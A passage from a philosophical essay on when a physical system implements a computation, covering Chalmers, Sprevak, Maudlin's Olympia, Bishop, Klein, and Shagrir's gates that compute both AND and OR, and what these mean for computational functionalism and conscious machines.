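Chalmers would rather exclude the giant. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition in the automaton's table, not a mix of unrelated ones, but he leaves the details to future work.

### One region for each part

Chalmers's definition depends on the rule that each component has its own region, and he shows what would happen without it. The rock with one clock and a four-position dial implements the eight-state version of the ring. Without the rule, we could say that cell A holds 1 whenever the whole rock is in a state matched to 100, 101, 110 or 111, and define B and C in the same way. The rock would then meet all the conditions for the three-cell version, although no part of it is cell A. Any system that implemented the finite-state automaton would also implement the combinatorial one, so dividing the state into components would add no constraint.

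Sprevak makes a similar point about notation. We can turn the components [1, 2, 1] into a single number by using them as the exponents of successive primes, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since 90 has only one prime factorisation, we can recover the components from it. So writing a state as several components doesn't by itself distinguish it from an undivided state in a longer list of states, and any difference has to come from the physical system.

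But ordinary computers break the rule about regions. A laptop that is short of memory moves some of a program's data from its chips to its disk, and later brings the data back to whatever part of the chips is free. This is called *virtual memory*, and the laptop uses pointers to keep track of where everything is. A spreadsheet cell might move from a chip to the disk and then to another part of the chip, while something else takes its old place. Under a strict reading of Chalmers's rule, the laptop doesn't implement the spreadsheet.

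Chalmers sees two possible solutions. One is to find a looser kind of independence to require of the components. The other is to apply the definition in two stages. The laptop strictly implements a complicated automaton, whose components are its actual memory locations and pointers, and that automaton stands in a purely mathematical relation to the simpler one for the spreadsheet. Chalmers doesn't work out either proposal. He claims only that his conditions are sufficient for implementation, and leaves open how far one can relax them before a rock would satisfy them again.

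### Sprevak's three challenges

Sprevak thinks that a theory of implementation should be clear, avoid triviality, and not rely on minds, since it is supposed to help explain them. Any two of these are fairly easy to achieve together. He considers Chalmers's theory the best attempt at all three but raises three objections to it.

Sprevak first disputes the claim that Chalmers's theory covers every kind of computer. Chalmers proposes to handle Turing machines by translating them into combinatorial state automata, with one component for the machine's head and one for each square of its tape. Sprevak objects that the translation loses features of how Turing machines work. A Turing machine keeps its control in the head and its data on the tape, but the translation treats both as ordinary components. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, a Turing machine has to pass all the squares in between,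 whereas a component of a combinatorial state automaton can depend directly on any other. Adding each missing feature by hand would mean rebuilding the Turing machine inside the other formalism, then starting again for quantum computers, enzymes that compute, and models of the brain that vary continuously.

According to Sprevak, Chalmers thinks it matters little how one translates, for example whether writing a symbol and moving the head count as one step or two. That view is enough for Chalmers if he only wants to show that some computation is sufficient for a mind, because he then needs just one kind of automaton that rocks don't implement. But psychologists who want to know whether the brain works like a particular Turing machine, and not just whether it solves the same problems, need the distinctions that Sprevak says are missing.

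Sprevak also objects that Chalmers relies on a map between physical and abstract states without explaining what a map is. If a map relates a laptop to a mathematical object, there must be mathematical objects, which many philosophers deny. If maps turned out to depend on minds, so would implementation. The same worry applies wherever scientists use mathematics, such as in measuring temperature, but Sprevak doesn't think this excuses Chalmers. Chalmers himself leaves representation out of his theory because he considers it too obscure.

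The third and most serious objection is that separate regions don't prevent triviality. Sprevak argues that a computer's components don't need separate regions, since it can store them in the same place by using different radio frequencies. Some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, which could be told apart only by their timing. Sprevak also argues that separate regions are not enough to prevent triviality. We can choose several touching regions in any object. Each region is an open system, so by Putnam's argument it implements any finite-state automaton we like. If we count whatever crosses the borders between regions as their inputs and outputs, we can choose automata that together behave like any combinatorial state automaton.

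Sprevak says that it isn't hard to make this construction satisfy the counterfactual condition, but he doesn't show how, and the ring suggests that it is hard. Region A's final state has to depend on what was in C, whatever combination of states the regions were in, and touching C doesn't guarantee this. If each region kept a full record of its neighbours, the construction would face the same explosion as before. Chalmers's calculation assumes that a region needs more space to hold more possibilities. If physical quantities are exactly continuous, a small region could in principle hold any number of them, but the differences between them would soon become so fine that the slightest disturbance would wipe them out.

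Sprevak still regards the independence of components as the most promising part of the theory. He would explain this independence by what the different physical features represent, which would require an account of representation that doesn't depend on minds.

### A bucket of water that sells Coke

We had to add the paper tape to the zero-printer, but the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that many objects already have what they need. In *Online Papers*, he sums up the arguments that he discusses and extends in a 2009 article as the claim that the functionalist's descriptions either apply trivially to any complex system or only describe behaviour. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, sets out his example, a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and accepts only 5-cent and 10-cent coins.

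| Money in the machine | Insert 5 cents | Insert 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | keep 5 cents, give nothing | keep 10 cents, give nothing |
| 5 cents | keep 10 cents, give nothing | give a Coke and return to none |
| 10 cents | give a Coke and return to none | give a Coke and 5 cents change, and return to none |

Suppose we replace the inside of the machine with a bucket of water, and customers always drop their coins into it in the same way. Each coin leaves the water in a new state that depends on all the coins before it, so the water serves as its own input memory. The coin also makes ripples, which disturb the air above the water in a unique way. We then build a device that detects the disturbance and releases nothing, a Coke, or a Coke and change. Over three coins, the water can produce fourteen different disturbances, which the device sorts into these three outputs. If it sorts them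 correctly, the bucket behaves exactly like the vending machine, and we can match the bucket's states to the machine's three states.

Godfrey-Smith calls the parts that connect a system to its surroundings its *transducer layer*. In humans, this includes the retina. He argues that by changing only this layer, we could make any sufficiently complex system behave just like an intelligent agent. The bucket would then have the functional organisation of a mind, if that requires only the right inputs and outputs, plus states that we can match to the mind's.

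Chalmers would answer that the bucket doesn't have separate parts that affect each other in the right way. Schiller thinks Godfrey-Smith's argument extends to combinatorial state automata, but whether it does depends on how strictly we apply Chalmers's condition. On the strict reading, which Chalmers intends, every physical state that counts as a particular value of one component must work properly with every physical state of the other components. The bucket fails this test, but a brain may fail it too. Suppose a person's brain implements the same automaton at seven and at seventy, although its tissue has aged. If we could return one region to its physical state at seven and leave the rest at seventy, the brain might not work. We could allow for ageing by considering only combinations of states that could arise together, but this makes it easier to find a map for the bucket.

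All these constructions depend on the freedom to group physical states however we like. Scheutz argues that no account of implementation is safe while this freedom remains, and his criticism applies to automata with inputs and parts as well. Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, which would limit the states we could group together. Functionalists have a reason to resist any such limit, because they want the same program to run on very different materials.

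Schiller proposes a limit that doesn't depend on materials. Two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap one for the other without upsetting the organisation of the system's later behaviour. In an ordinary vending machine, slightly different physical states count as "5 cents", and swapping one for another makes no difference. If we swapped two states of the water in the bucket that count as the same computational state, the later ripples would change, and we would have to rebuild the transducer layer that sorts them. The limit therefore excludes the bucket only if we may not adjust that layer after the swap. It's less clear that the limit excludes the zero-printer with its paper tape, because if we replace a blank tape with one that reads 1, 1, the machine goes on printing zeros, and our map already covers every tape that could follow.

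## Maudlin's Olympia: do unused parts of a machine matter?

The replies to Putnam rely on the counterfactual condition, which makes implementation depend on what a system would have done as well as on what it does. *Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin 1989) uses this condition to argue against computational functionalism. A toothache that lasts from 12:05 to 12:10 seems to depend only on what happens in the brain during those five minutes. But if having the toothache consists in running a program, it also depends on what the brain, including its idle parts, would have done in other circumstances.

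Maudlin asks how little a machine can do while still running a given program. This isn't a triviality argument. Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, points out that Maudlin presupposes that the right counterfactual restrictions stop rocks from running every program. Maudlin doesn't argue from strange materials either. He sees no reason why a machine made of windmills and beer cans couldn't have a toothache, since he finds it just as hard to understand how neurons can.

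### Building Olympia

Maudlin starts with Klara, a clockwork Turing machine running a program that supposedly produces a toothache. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, with a full trough for one symbol and an empty trough for the other. He rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them on this run. If Klara visits a trough twice, he puts a second trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. Klara's head now only has to move right, filling or emptying some troughs on the way.

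A much simpler machine can do this. An arm, which Maudlin calls the armature, carries a running hose along the row. Where Klara would have emptied a trough, the armature hits a rod that opens the drain. Where Klara would have added no water, a barrier turns the water aside. Anyone who knows how Klara's run goes can place the rods and barriers correctly. The armature then makes the same changes to the tape in the same order, and we can count its position over each trough as a separate state.

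But the armature doesn't run the program, because it ignores what is on the tape. If one of the troughs had been empty instead of full, Klara might have done something else, while the armature would have carried on as before. Maudlin therefore adds back-up machinery. In each trough, a latch holds a float at the level the water should have at that step, and releases it as the armature arrives. If the water is at that level, the float stays still. Otherwise it moves and pulls a chain attached to a spare copy of Klara. This copy is already in the state Klara would be in at that step, but a block of wood jams its gears. The chain pulls out the block, the copy takes over, and another chain stops the armature.

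The armature, the floats and all the copies together make up Olympia. Olympia does what Klara would do on any tape, so it meets the counterfactual condition. On the original tape no float moves, no chain tightens and no gear turns in any of the copies.

### The argument in six premises

Maudlin's argument comes to this:

1. Two systems that go through the same physical activity during a period have the same experiences during that period.
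2. Any machine that runs the program on the original tape has a toothache while it does so.
3. Nothing has a toothache unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
4. Olympia, with the copies connected, runs the program on the original tape.
5. The armature without the copies performs no nontrivial computation.
6. On the original tape, the same physical activity occurs whether or not the copies are connected.

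Premises 2 and 4 imply that Olympia has a toothache, and premises 3 and 5 imply that the armature alone doesn't. But premises 1 and 6 imply that either both have one or neither does, so at least one premise is false.

Premises 2 and 3 make up what Maudlin means by a computational theory of consciousness. Without premise 3, a thing with no interesting computational structure could be in pain, so computation would not be essential to pain. Maudlin gives up premise 2 and concludes that running a particular program can't be enough for any kind of mental life, though it may be necessary.

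A functionalist could deny premise 6 by arguing that if two machines would behave differently on other tapes, their activity must differ now. Maudlin answers with a pinball machine. If we launch the ball in exactly the same way each time, it takes the same path. If we remove some pins that it never touches, it still takes that path, and a physicist would explain the path in the same way, although a different launch might now end differently.

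He also shows how small the difference can be between an Olympia that runs the program and one that doesn't. Suppose a thin piece of metal hangs between the gears of each copy, touching nothing. If a float pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal, so Olympia no longer runs the program. Nothing touches the metal during a run on the original tape, yet according to the computational theory, its presence prevents the toothache. Similarly, if the chains slowly rust over many runs, they eventually become too weak to pull out the blocks. The theory then implies that the toothache is gone, though every part moves just as before.

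Klein has also objected to premise 4, according to *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016). He argued that Olympia is a special case of an oracle machine, a Turing machine that can consult an outside source of answers. Olympia's answers come from a computation that has already taken place, so on his view it isn't performing the kind of computation that could produce consciousness. This seems reasonable, but Olympia has all the dispositions that the program's table requires, so a functionalist who excludes it must require something more than the right table, which is very similar to Maudlin's own conclusion.

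### Bishop's deletions

Bishop reaches a similar conclusion by removing unused parts, whereas Maudlin adds them. He begins with Turing's example of a wheel that turns a third of a circle every second unless someone applies a brake. The wheel's next position depends on the brake, so its state table branches. But if we know that the brake will stay off, the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, like an automaton without inputs. Putnam's method can match this sequence to the readings of a car's mileage counter or the states of a rock. The same holds for any program once we fix its input. Bishop therefore claims only that, over a finite period, every open system reproduces the trace of any program on a given input, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's.

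This would matter little if a trace weren't enough for experience. Bishop argues that if running the program is enough, a trace is too. He imagines a robot, R1, that is conscious because it runs the right program. It looks at a red square, and its input stays the same throughout. At each point where the program could branch, we delete the steps R1 doesn't take on this run, one branch at a time, until a single unbranching sequence is left. We call the result R2. After each deletion, the robot still reports a red square.

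If R2 has no experience, R1's experience of red must either fade during the deletions or vanish suddenly at one of them. Bishop, in *Dancing with Pixies*, finds both implausible, because each robot differs from the one before only in lacking some steps it would never have taken. If those steps could affect what the robot experiences, he says, their influence would have to be non-physical, which would be a form of dualism. He concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience, and that if a program gives a robot experiences, any open system has them too.

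Even if we accept that the deletions change nothing, and that R1 and the pared-down robot have the same experience, we can still reject the last step and deny that a rock has any. When R2 is a robot with its unused steps deleted, its parts still act on one another, and each state still brings about the next. But Bishop also describes R2 as producing its states through Putnam's mapping, and a rock under such a mapping need not have parts that act on one another as the robot's do.

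Bishop modelled his argument on one by Chalmers, who imagined replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips one at a time. If the chips do exactly what the neurons did, the person's beliefs and reports stay the same. Chalmers found it implausible that the person's experience would fade while they still believed it was as vivid as ever. He objected that Bishop's version differs because R2 no longer responds to its input and merely acts like a clockwork toy.

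Bishop replied by imagining another fault, in which the memory that holds the robot's camera image gets stuck on a red square. The robot now reports red whatever is in front of it, so it has also lost its sensitivity to the outside world. But its program hasn't changed and still receives the same data, so its experience should be the same, like a human hallucination of red. Chalmers answers that a blind person can't respond to light either, and is still conscious. His criterion is whether the processes inside would have gone differently if earlier ones had. The robot with the stuck image still has such processes, but the deletions destroy them. Chalmers thinks the deletions plausibly destroy the robot's beliefs too. If so, his own argument, which holds beliefs constant, doesn't apply to the deletions.

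Chalmers seems to be right here, since a stuck image leaves every branch of the program in place. But it is still puzzling how a branch the robot never takes could affect its experience. Chalmers in effect rejects premise 1 and accepts that experience can depend on dispositions as well as activity. He grants that this is hard to understand at first, but finds it just as hard to see how any physical property gives rise to experience.

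Chrisley, in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), also accepts that experience can depend on what would have happened. He denies that this is dualism, because two robots that would behave differently must differ in some actual physical way, such as whether a circuit is present. He adds that ordinary explanations in physics depend on counterfactual properties, and that if Bishop's argument worked, computational states couldn't explain anything, even the behaviour of computers. This answers the charge of dualism but not Maudlin's puzzle. Maudlin agrees that the piece of metal between the gears is physical, and asks how it can make a difference without touching anything.

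Both sides draw consequences for brain research. Maudlin imagines a device that records the firing of every neuron in a person's brain. It records the same firings during two periods, but between them someone has cut a connection that played no part in either. Researchers would surely infer that the person had the same experience twice. But a computational functionalist would have to allow that the person may not have been conscious the second time. Chrisley accepts something close to this. He says that if computational functionalism is true, scientists who look for the physical basis of an experience only in what the brain is doing at that moment will fail to find it.

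Peter Fletcher, a lecturer at Keele University, objected to Bishop that a system doesn't recognise a word just by going through the states of a program that recognises it. The system would also have to respond differently to other words. Bishop replied that this may be true of recognising words, but that having an experience is different. Maudlin doesn't make this concession. He imagines an Olympia whose armature goes through the steps of solving a problem. A functionalist would have to say that it solves the problem intelligently when the pieces of metal are out of the way, and stupidly when someone has moved them a few centimetres.

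### Klein's dispositions

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to save computational functionalism by changing the theory of implementation while keeping premise 1. On his account, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, and on that material's dispositions. A disposition is a property like fragility, which a glass has even if nobody drops it. A system can then implement a program running on some inputs without machinery for the others.

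The odd-or-even machine's faulty twin goes wrong only when it receives a 0 in state E. Under the counterfactual condition, that fault means the twin doesn't implement the machine, but Klein can say that it did on the inputs 1, 0, 1, because every part used in that run had the right dispositions. He can also say that Bishop's robot keeps its experience when we delete a step that it wasn't going to take.

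Klein can respond to Olympia in two ways. If the armature's journey counts as running the program on the original tape, premise 5 is false, and a hose moving along a row of troughs has a toothache. If it doesn't count, adding idle copies can't make it count, so premise 4 is false and Olympia has no toothache with or without them. Both responses remove the contradiction, but the second is much easier to believe.

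To defend it, Klein needs to show that the armature lacks a disposition that Klara uses on the run. Suppose we build a four-position armature for the odd-or-even machine and match its positions to E, O, O, E. The third position counts as O, and a machine in O should stay in O when it receives a 0. The run used this rule one step earlier. But if the armature received a 0 in its third position, it would move to its fourth, which counts as E, so it lacks that disposition.

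This works only because the run visits O more than once. A brain has so many possible whole-brain states that it may never repeat one during a toothache. The run then uses each line of the table at most once, and a suitable armature would satisfy every line the run uses. Klein's account would therefore have to apply to the parts of the system, as Chalmers's automata do. A single neuron or logic gate meets the same conditions many times during a run, and we can ask whether it would respond the same way each time. Bartlett (2012) argues in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* that Klein's attempt fails against both Maudlin and Bishop.

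*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) excludes idle parts by definition. It counts only the parts of a system that belong to that system's "intrinsic partition", and a part that does nothing on the actual run doesn't belong. The paper gives Olympia's armature as an example, although in Maudlin's story the armature moves and the copies of Klara are idle. Applying the rule to the copies means rejecting premise 4, because they can no longer supply the missing transitions. But a part that is idle on one run may be active on the next, so which program a laptop runs could depend on its inputs.

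### What this means for conscious computers

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* sorts objections to conscious computers by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical make-up, and by how much they would rule out. The mildest objections count against computational functionalism but leave open whether digital computers can be conscious. According to stronger objections, the right structure would be very difficult, or impossible, to build in a digital system. The survey groups Maudlin's problem with the triviality arguments, among the mildest objections about physical make-up.

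Maudlin likewise says that his argument does not rule out a conscious brain made of silicon, or even of water pipes. If he is right, a computer could have a toothache, but not just because it ran the right program.

The survey also reports Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking neurons that would otherwise have fired. This fits premise 1 but is weak evidence for it, since it doesn't show what would happen if we removed neurons that weren't going to fire anyway. Not everyone shares the intuition behind the premise. According to integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how the parts of a system affect one another, even inactive parts matter. A neuron that doesn't fire may also carry information, just as a 0 does in a computer, so it isn't idle in the way that the copies of Klara are.

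### Replaying a brain

Maudlin compares Olympia to a film. The copies of Klara are like still frames, and the armature is like the projector light that passes through them. If we filmed every neuron in a brain during a toothache and then showed the film, its frames would have no effect on one another, just like the pictures in Chrisley's animation of a Turing machine. The film would therefore fail the counterfactual condition.

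A replay can be much closer to the original than this. In a story by Arnold Zuboff that Maudlin discusses, experimenters cut the connections between the neurons of a brain. They give each neuron a cartridge that makes it fire exactly when it would have fired before, and eventually they scatter the neurons across the universe. Anyone who thinks that experience depends only on which neurons fire and when must say that the experience continues. Zuboff meant this to discredit the idea, but Maudlin replies that computational functionalists never held it. Before the experiment, if neuron A hadn't fired, neuron B wouldn't have fired either. Now B fires whatever A does, so the scattered brain no longer runs the program.

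*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) proposes a slightly different test. A computer that works properly on only one input, because someone has disconnected the machinery needed for the others, may still implement a simpler automaton, and that may be enough for consciousness. But a system that merely replays the right activity, without checking at each step whether something has gone wrong, performs no interesting computation and can't be conscious. By this test, Olympia with its gears jammed is only a replay, since nothing stops the armature if a trough has the wrong contents.

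Maudlin can deny that the scattered brain has a toothache without giving any role to idle parts. In the original brain, one neuron's firing makes another fire. The cartridges replace this with a different physical process, so premise 1 doesn't require the experience to be the same. He can also allow that an ordinary brain would still have its toothache if it lost some unused connections, because the signals between the remaining neurons would be the same. Both brains fail the counterfactual condition if it is applied strictly to the whole program, since neither would have made all of the program's other transitions.

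## The gate that computes both AND and OR

An ordinary circuit can meet the usual conditions for running two different programs at once. It needs neither the strange grouping of states that Putnam's rock needed to run a program nor the idle machinery that Olympia needed.

The simplest example is the logic gate described earlier, which computes AND if five volts counts as 1 and zero volts as 0. If we swap the labels, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same gate computes OR. Stoica's *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (2023) extends the example to a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. The pointer goes to one of its positions for only one combination of knob and switch settings. We can label each part's positions "true" and "false" in either order, which gives eight labellings, and the device computes a different function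 under each. There are sixteen functions from two true-or-false inputs to one output, so the device computes half of them.

Swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout a computer turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND, but it doesn't change how many states the computer has or which state leads to which. If only that network of states matters to having a mind, the swap gives the same program under new names, so it isn't a problem for functionalism.

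### Three bands of voltage

Shagrir describes a gate, which he calls P, that is harder to dismiss. Its two inputs and its output each carry between 0 and 10 volts. A voltage is low if it is under 2.5 volts, middle from 2.5 to 5, and high over 5. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

We need a cut-off to read these voltages as 0s and 1s. If we put it at 5 volts, low and middle both count as 0. If we put it at 2.5 volts, only low counts as 0.

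| First input | Second input | Output | Cut-off at 5 V | Cut-off at 2.5 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
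| low | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Under either cut-off, rows with the same inputs always have the same output, so the nine rows reduce to four.

| Inputs | Output with cut-off at 5 V (AND) | Output with cut-off at 2.5 V (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each group of states is an unbroken range of voltages, as in an ordinary chip, so the grouping is not gerrymandered. The table covers every combination of inputs, so the gate would also have made the other transitions with other inputs. Each input has its own wire. Both readings therefore meet Chalmers's conditions. Godfrey-Smith has suggested that states grouped together should also be physically similar. Shagrir agrees, but points out that his gate already meets this requirement.

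Scheutz's stricter theory still allows both readings. Scheutz takes the groupings from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, and works out the automaton that captures the system's whole causal structure under them. The system implements that automaton and any that is no more complex. For P, the full automaton is a three-valued gate, and AND and OR are both simplified versions of it. We could rule that only the full automaton counts when we ask about minds. Shagrir thinks this would be arbitrary, since a person would then no longer count as having a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

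Moving the cut-off turns P from AND into OR, which swapping labels can also do. Shagrir's gate S shows that moving the cut-off can also change which row of the truth table a gate is in, even when its function stays the same. The output of S is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise, so S computes AND under both cut-offs. Suppose both inputs and the output are at 3 volts. The gate has then gone from 0, 0 to 0 if the cut-off is at 5 volts, but from 1, 1 to 1 if it is at 2.5 volts.

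### Two programs on the same wires

Four P gates in a row compute AND four times if we set the cut-off at 5 volts, and OR four times if we set it at 2.5 volts. We can't read them as AND, OR, AND, OR, because that would mean changing the cut-off from one gate to the next. But the row S, P, S, P computes AND four times with the cut-off at 5 volts, and AND, OR, AND, OR with it at 2.5 volts.

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir does the same with a device that adds two binary digits. The adder needs an AND gate for the left digit of the answer and an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, for the right digit. Shagrir uses P as the AND gate and a gate Q as the XOR gate. Q's output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To add 1 and 1, we put 7 volts on both inputs, which makes P's output high and Q's middle. With the cut-off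 at 5 volts, we read the outputs as 1, 0, which is two in binary. With the cut-off at 2.5 volts, we read them as 1, 1, and the device is a pair of OR gates that doesn't add. Swapping labels couldn't have turned the XOR gate into an OR gate, because XOR outputs 1 for two of its four input combinations however we relabel its wires, and OR does so for three.

We can sort the voltages in memory cells in the same way, so the argument also covers devices with memory. Shagrir concludes that an engineer could take a program with any number of gates and build a device that runs it together with another program of the same size. He doesn't claim that ordinary objects do this, and he grants that the device might be expensive and inefficient. His argument requires only that the laws of nature allow it. He also reports a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf that, in a device with five or more such gates,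 the differences between the gates are extremely unlikely to cancel out and leave both programs computing the same function.

However, an engineer can't combine just any two programs using three voltage bands. A voltage above 5 is also above 2.5, so no voltage can count as 1 with the higher cut-off and 0 with the lower one. Suppose we want a gate that computes NOT under both cut-offs, and it receives 3 volts. With the cut-off at 5 volts, the input is 0, so the output must be above 5 volts. With the cut-off at 2.5 volts, the input is 1, so the output must also be below 2.5 volts, which is impossible.

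Four bands solve the problem. On one reading, the top two bands count as 1 and the bottom two as 0. On another, the middle two count as 1 and the outer two as 0. Each band now stands for a different pair of digits, so the engineer can choose each gate's two functions independently. Shagrir allows for gates with more than three bands, so his conclusion still holds, but it is less surprising because each wire carries two digits at once, much as if someone had designed the device to run two programs. The two outer bands also make a less natural group than the voltages on one side of a cut-off.

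### What would settle which computation it is

Shagrir's gates illustrate *computational indeterminacy*, in which one system meets the conditions for several computations at once and nothing in the system singles out one. Engineers resolve it by deciding what the voltages mean, but philosophers who want to know which computation a brain performs need another way to settle the question.

Shagrir thinks that what P's states represent determines whether it computes AND or OR. Suppose P is part of a device that sorts fruit. If low and middle outputs both represent apples and high outputs represent oranges, P computes AND. If only low outputs represent apples, it computes OR. Replacing apples and oranges with green and red would leave the computation the same, because only the pattern of which voltages represent the same thing matters. On this semantic account, moving a sensor from a visual task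 to an auditory one could change what it computes without changing anything inside it, if the middle band represented something else in the new task.

Shagrir's account gives scientists a way to classify computing systems, but it doesn't help computational functionalists much. Although it picks out which of the implemented automata counts as the system's computation, the system still implements all of them. A functionalist who thinks implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind must still say that a system implementing two such automata has two minds. The account also needs a theory of representation that doesn't already assume minds. Frances Egan, for example, regards content as a gloss on a computational theory. Her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* takes up his objection that, if content sometimes settles which computation a system performs, the computation must be partly a gloss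 too.

Joe Dewhurst denies that there is anything to settle. According to Shagrir, he holds that P's computation is just the nine-row table of voltages, and that AND and OR are logical functions we attribute to P once we know what its states represent. This seems to imply that two devices with slightly different voltages never perform the same computation. Dewhurst says he isn't sure how best to answer this, but suggests that experts could pick out the physical properties relevant to whatever we want to explain. Dimitri Coelho Mollo instead ignores the exact voltages and keeps only the pattern of three classes. Two devices with different voltages can then be equivalent, but a device with two classes is never equivalent to one with three.

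Shagrir objects with the example of a batch of sensors, all built to compute AND. If someone discovered that a few of them had a third stable state, we would still say that they all performed the same computation. Similarly, we explain how an adder adds by pointing to its AND and XOR gates, whatever finer structure the gates have. For a functionalist, Coelho Mollo's view has the advantage that each system performs only one computation, and so has at most one mind. But if every extra distinction that a system makes changes its computation, a human and a robot would hardly ever perform the same one, and functionalism would lose much of its appeal.

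Piccinini also holds a mechanistic account, but he looks at what the mechanism does in its surroundings. These might be a computer's keyboard and display, or an animal's sense organs and muscle fibres. Suppose P's output goes to a robot arm that moves only when the output is high. That would be a reason to group low with middle and say that P computes AND, without mentioning what anything represents.

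Shagrir replies that the movements can be indeterminate in the same way as the voltages. The arm might make a large movement when the output is high and a medium one when it is middle. If only large movements count as movement, P computes AND, and if medium ones count too, it computes OR. In a wider context, we might find that only a large movement reaches the apples, but then a medium one might reach the small apples. Shagrir says that nobody has yet shown how a wider context would settle every case, though he doesn't claim that the indeterminacy must go on forever.

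He also considers a case where Piccinini's test and his own give different results. Suppose that middle and high outputs both represent oranges, but only high outputs move the arm. To explain how the device sorts fruit, we need OR, because AND groups the middle outputs with the apples. Shagrir concludes, more tentatively, that representation takes priority here. But the semantic account may not avoid the problem he raises for Piccinini. Something has to make a middle output represent an orange. If this is the output's causes or effects, they may come in degrees too, as the arm's movements do.

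### Multiple computations as a theorem of physics

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that extending the system will never settle which computation it performs. They start from statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many particles. At any moment a gas is in one exact *microstate*, which specifies everything about its particles. Temperature describes the gas only partly, so many microstates share the same temperature, and physicists group these into one *macrostate*. There are infinitely many other ways to group the microstates. We notice only some of the groups, but in physics those are no more real than the others.

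According to Hemmo and Shenker, reading voltages as 0s and 1s means choosing such a grouping, and a system implements a program when its behaviour and the grouping fit together. A wire at 3 volts is both under 5 volts and over 2.5 volts, and nothing about the wire favours one description. Some systems implement more than one computation in the same physical process, a result Hemmo and Shenker call the *multiple-computations theorem*. This is much weaker than Putnam's claim about rocks, and they consider it uncontroversial.

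Hemmo and Shenker also think this ambiguity causes trouble within physics. *The physics of implementing logic* (2019) applies it to Landauer's principle, on which a computer must give off a minimum of heat for every bit of information it loses. In their example, each wire of a device turns a low input into a middle output, and a middle or high input into a low output. With the cut-off at 2.5 volts, this is NOT, which loses nothing because we can work out the input from the output. With the cut-off at 5 volts, the output is always 0, so the device erases its input. Landauer's principle requires heat for the erasure but not for NOT, although they are the same physical process. Since the principle sets only a minimum, we could amend it to require at least the heat for whichever computation loses the most bits. Hemmo and Shenker answer that this would make sense only if there were a fact about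 which computations the device performs.

The gate's surroundings seem able to supply such a fact. A motor that switches on above 5 volts responds to only one way of grouping the voltages. But Hemmo and Shenker point out that the motor is a physical system too, and its states can also be grouped in infinitely many ways. One feature of the motor may depend on one feature of the gate through electromagnetic forces, while another depends on a different feature through gravity. To say that the first connection is the one that counts, we need a reason to prefer that feature of the motor. If the reason is that a third device responds to it, the same question arises about the third device, and so on.

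The same problem arises for the person at a laptop. We see a word processor because something in our brains responds to certain features of the laptop, but our brains have other features that respond to other things. Hemmo and Shenker think the regress stops only if some physical feature of the brain is identical to the person's experience, because that feature then has a special status that doesn't depend on any further system. But if they are right, computational functionalism is false, because a state is mental by virtue of its physical nature and not a program. They think the only alternative is to choose the computation that fits a person's behaviour, and they agree with Putnam that this leads to behaviourism.

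The regress is a good argument that the surroundings don't single out exactly one computation, but it doesn't show that computations exist only relative to an observer. Once we choose a cut-off, P's voltages determine whether it computes AND, and the motor does in fact start at 5 volts. We could accept the theorem and say that the system objectively performs all these computations. *From Maps to Metabolism* instead concludes that computation always needs an external observer, because even mechanistic accounts depend on choices of states, boundaries and mappings that physical facts don't settle.

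### Several minds in one object

Chalmers thinks a system can objectively implement more than one automaton. Shagrir quotes him as saying that a "physical hunk of matter can be associated with more than one mind". Chalmers imagines a powerful future computer running two complex AI programs at once, and he isn't troubled by the idea that it might have two minds.

Shagrir's examples are stranger, because the two minds would share every part. With gates that work like S, a single device could run the same program twice at once, at a different point in each run. If the program is sufficient for a mind, one mind might see a ball as wholly red while the other sees it as wholly blue, and neither would need to know about the other. Hemmo and Shenker also stress that these are whole minds in a whole brain, not two programs in different parts of it.

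Shagrir argues in *Can a brain possess two minds?* (2012) that such cases make computational functionalism less plausible, partly because the extra minds would be deluded and would have no effects of their own. For example, if an arm moves only at voltages over 5, a mind that exists under the lower cut-off might decide to move it and wrongly believe that it had. It is then hard to see how any of us could know that we weren't such a mind. He adds that the result threatens both the idea that the mental depends on the physical and the claim that computational functionalism provides a foundation for the science of the mind. Chalmers can accept all this without contradiction, but it counts heavily against a theory meant to explain why each of us has the mind we do.

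Stoica argues that the number of minds would be far larger. He considers a program that keeps its input in memory, on a computer with a clock that never returns to an earlier state. Runs that start from different inputs never reach the same state, so we can swap the labels of two runs step by step and count the run for one input as the run for the other. The program's rules still hold. Stoica concludes that there is no fact about which number a computer is thinking of, if it thinks of numbers at all.

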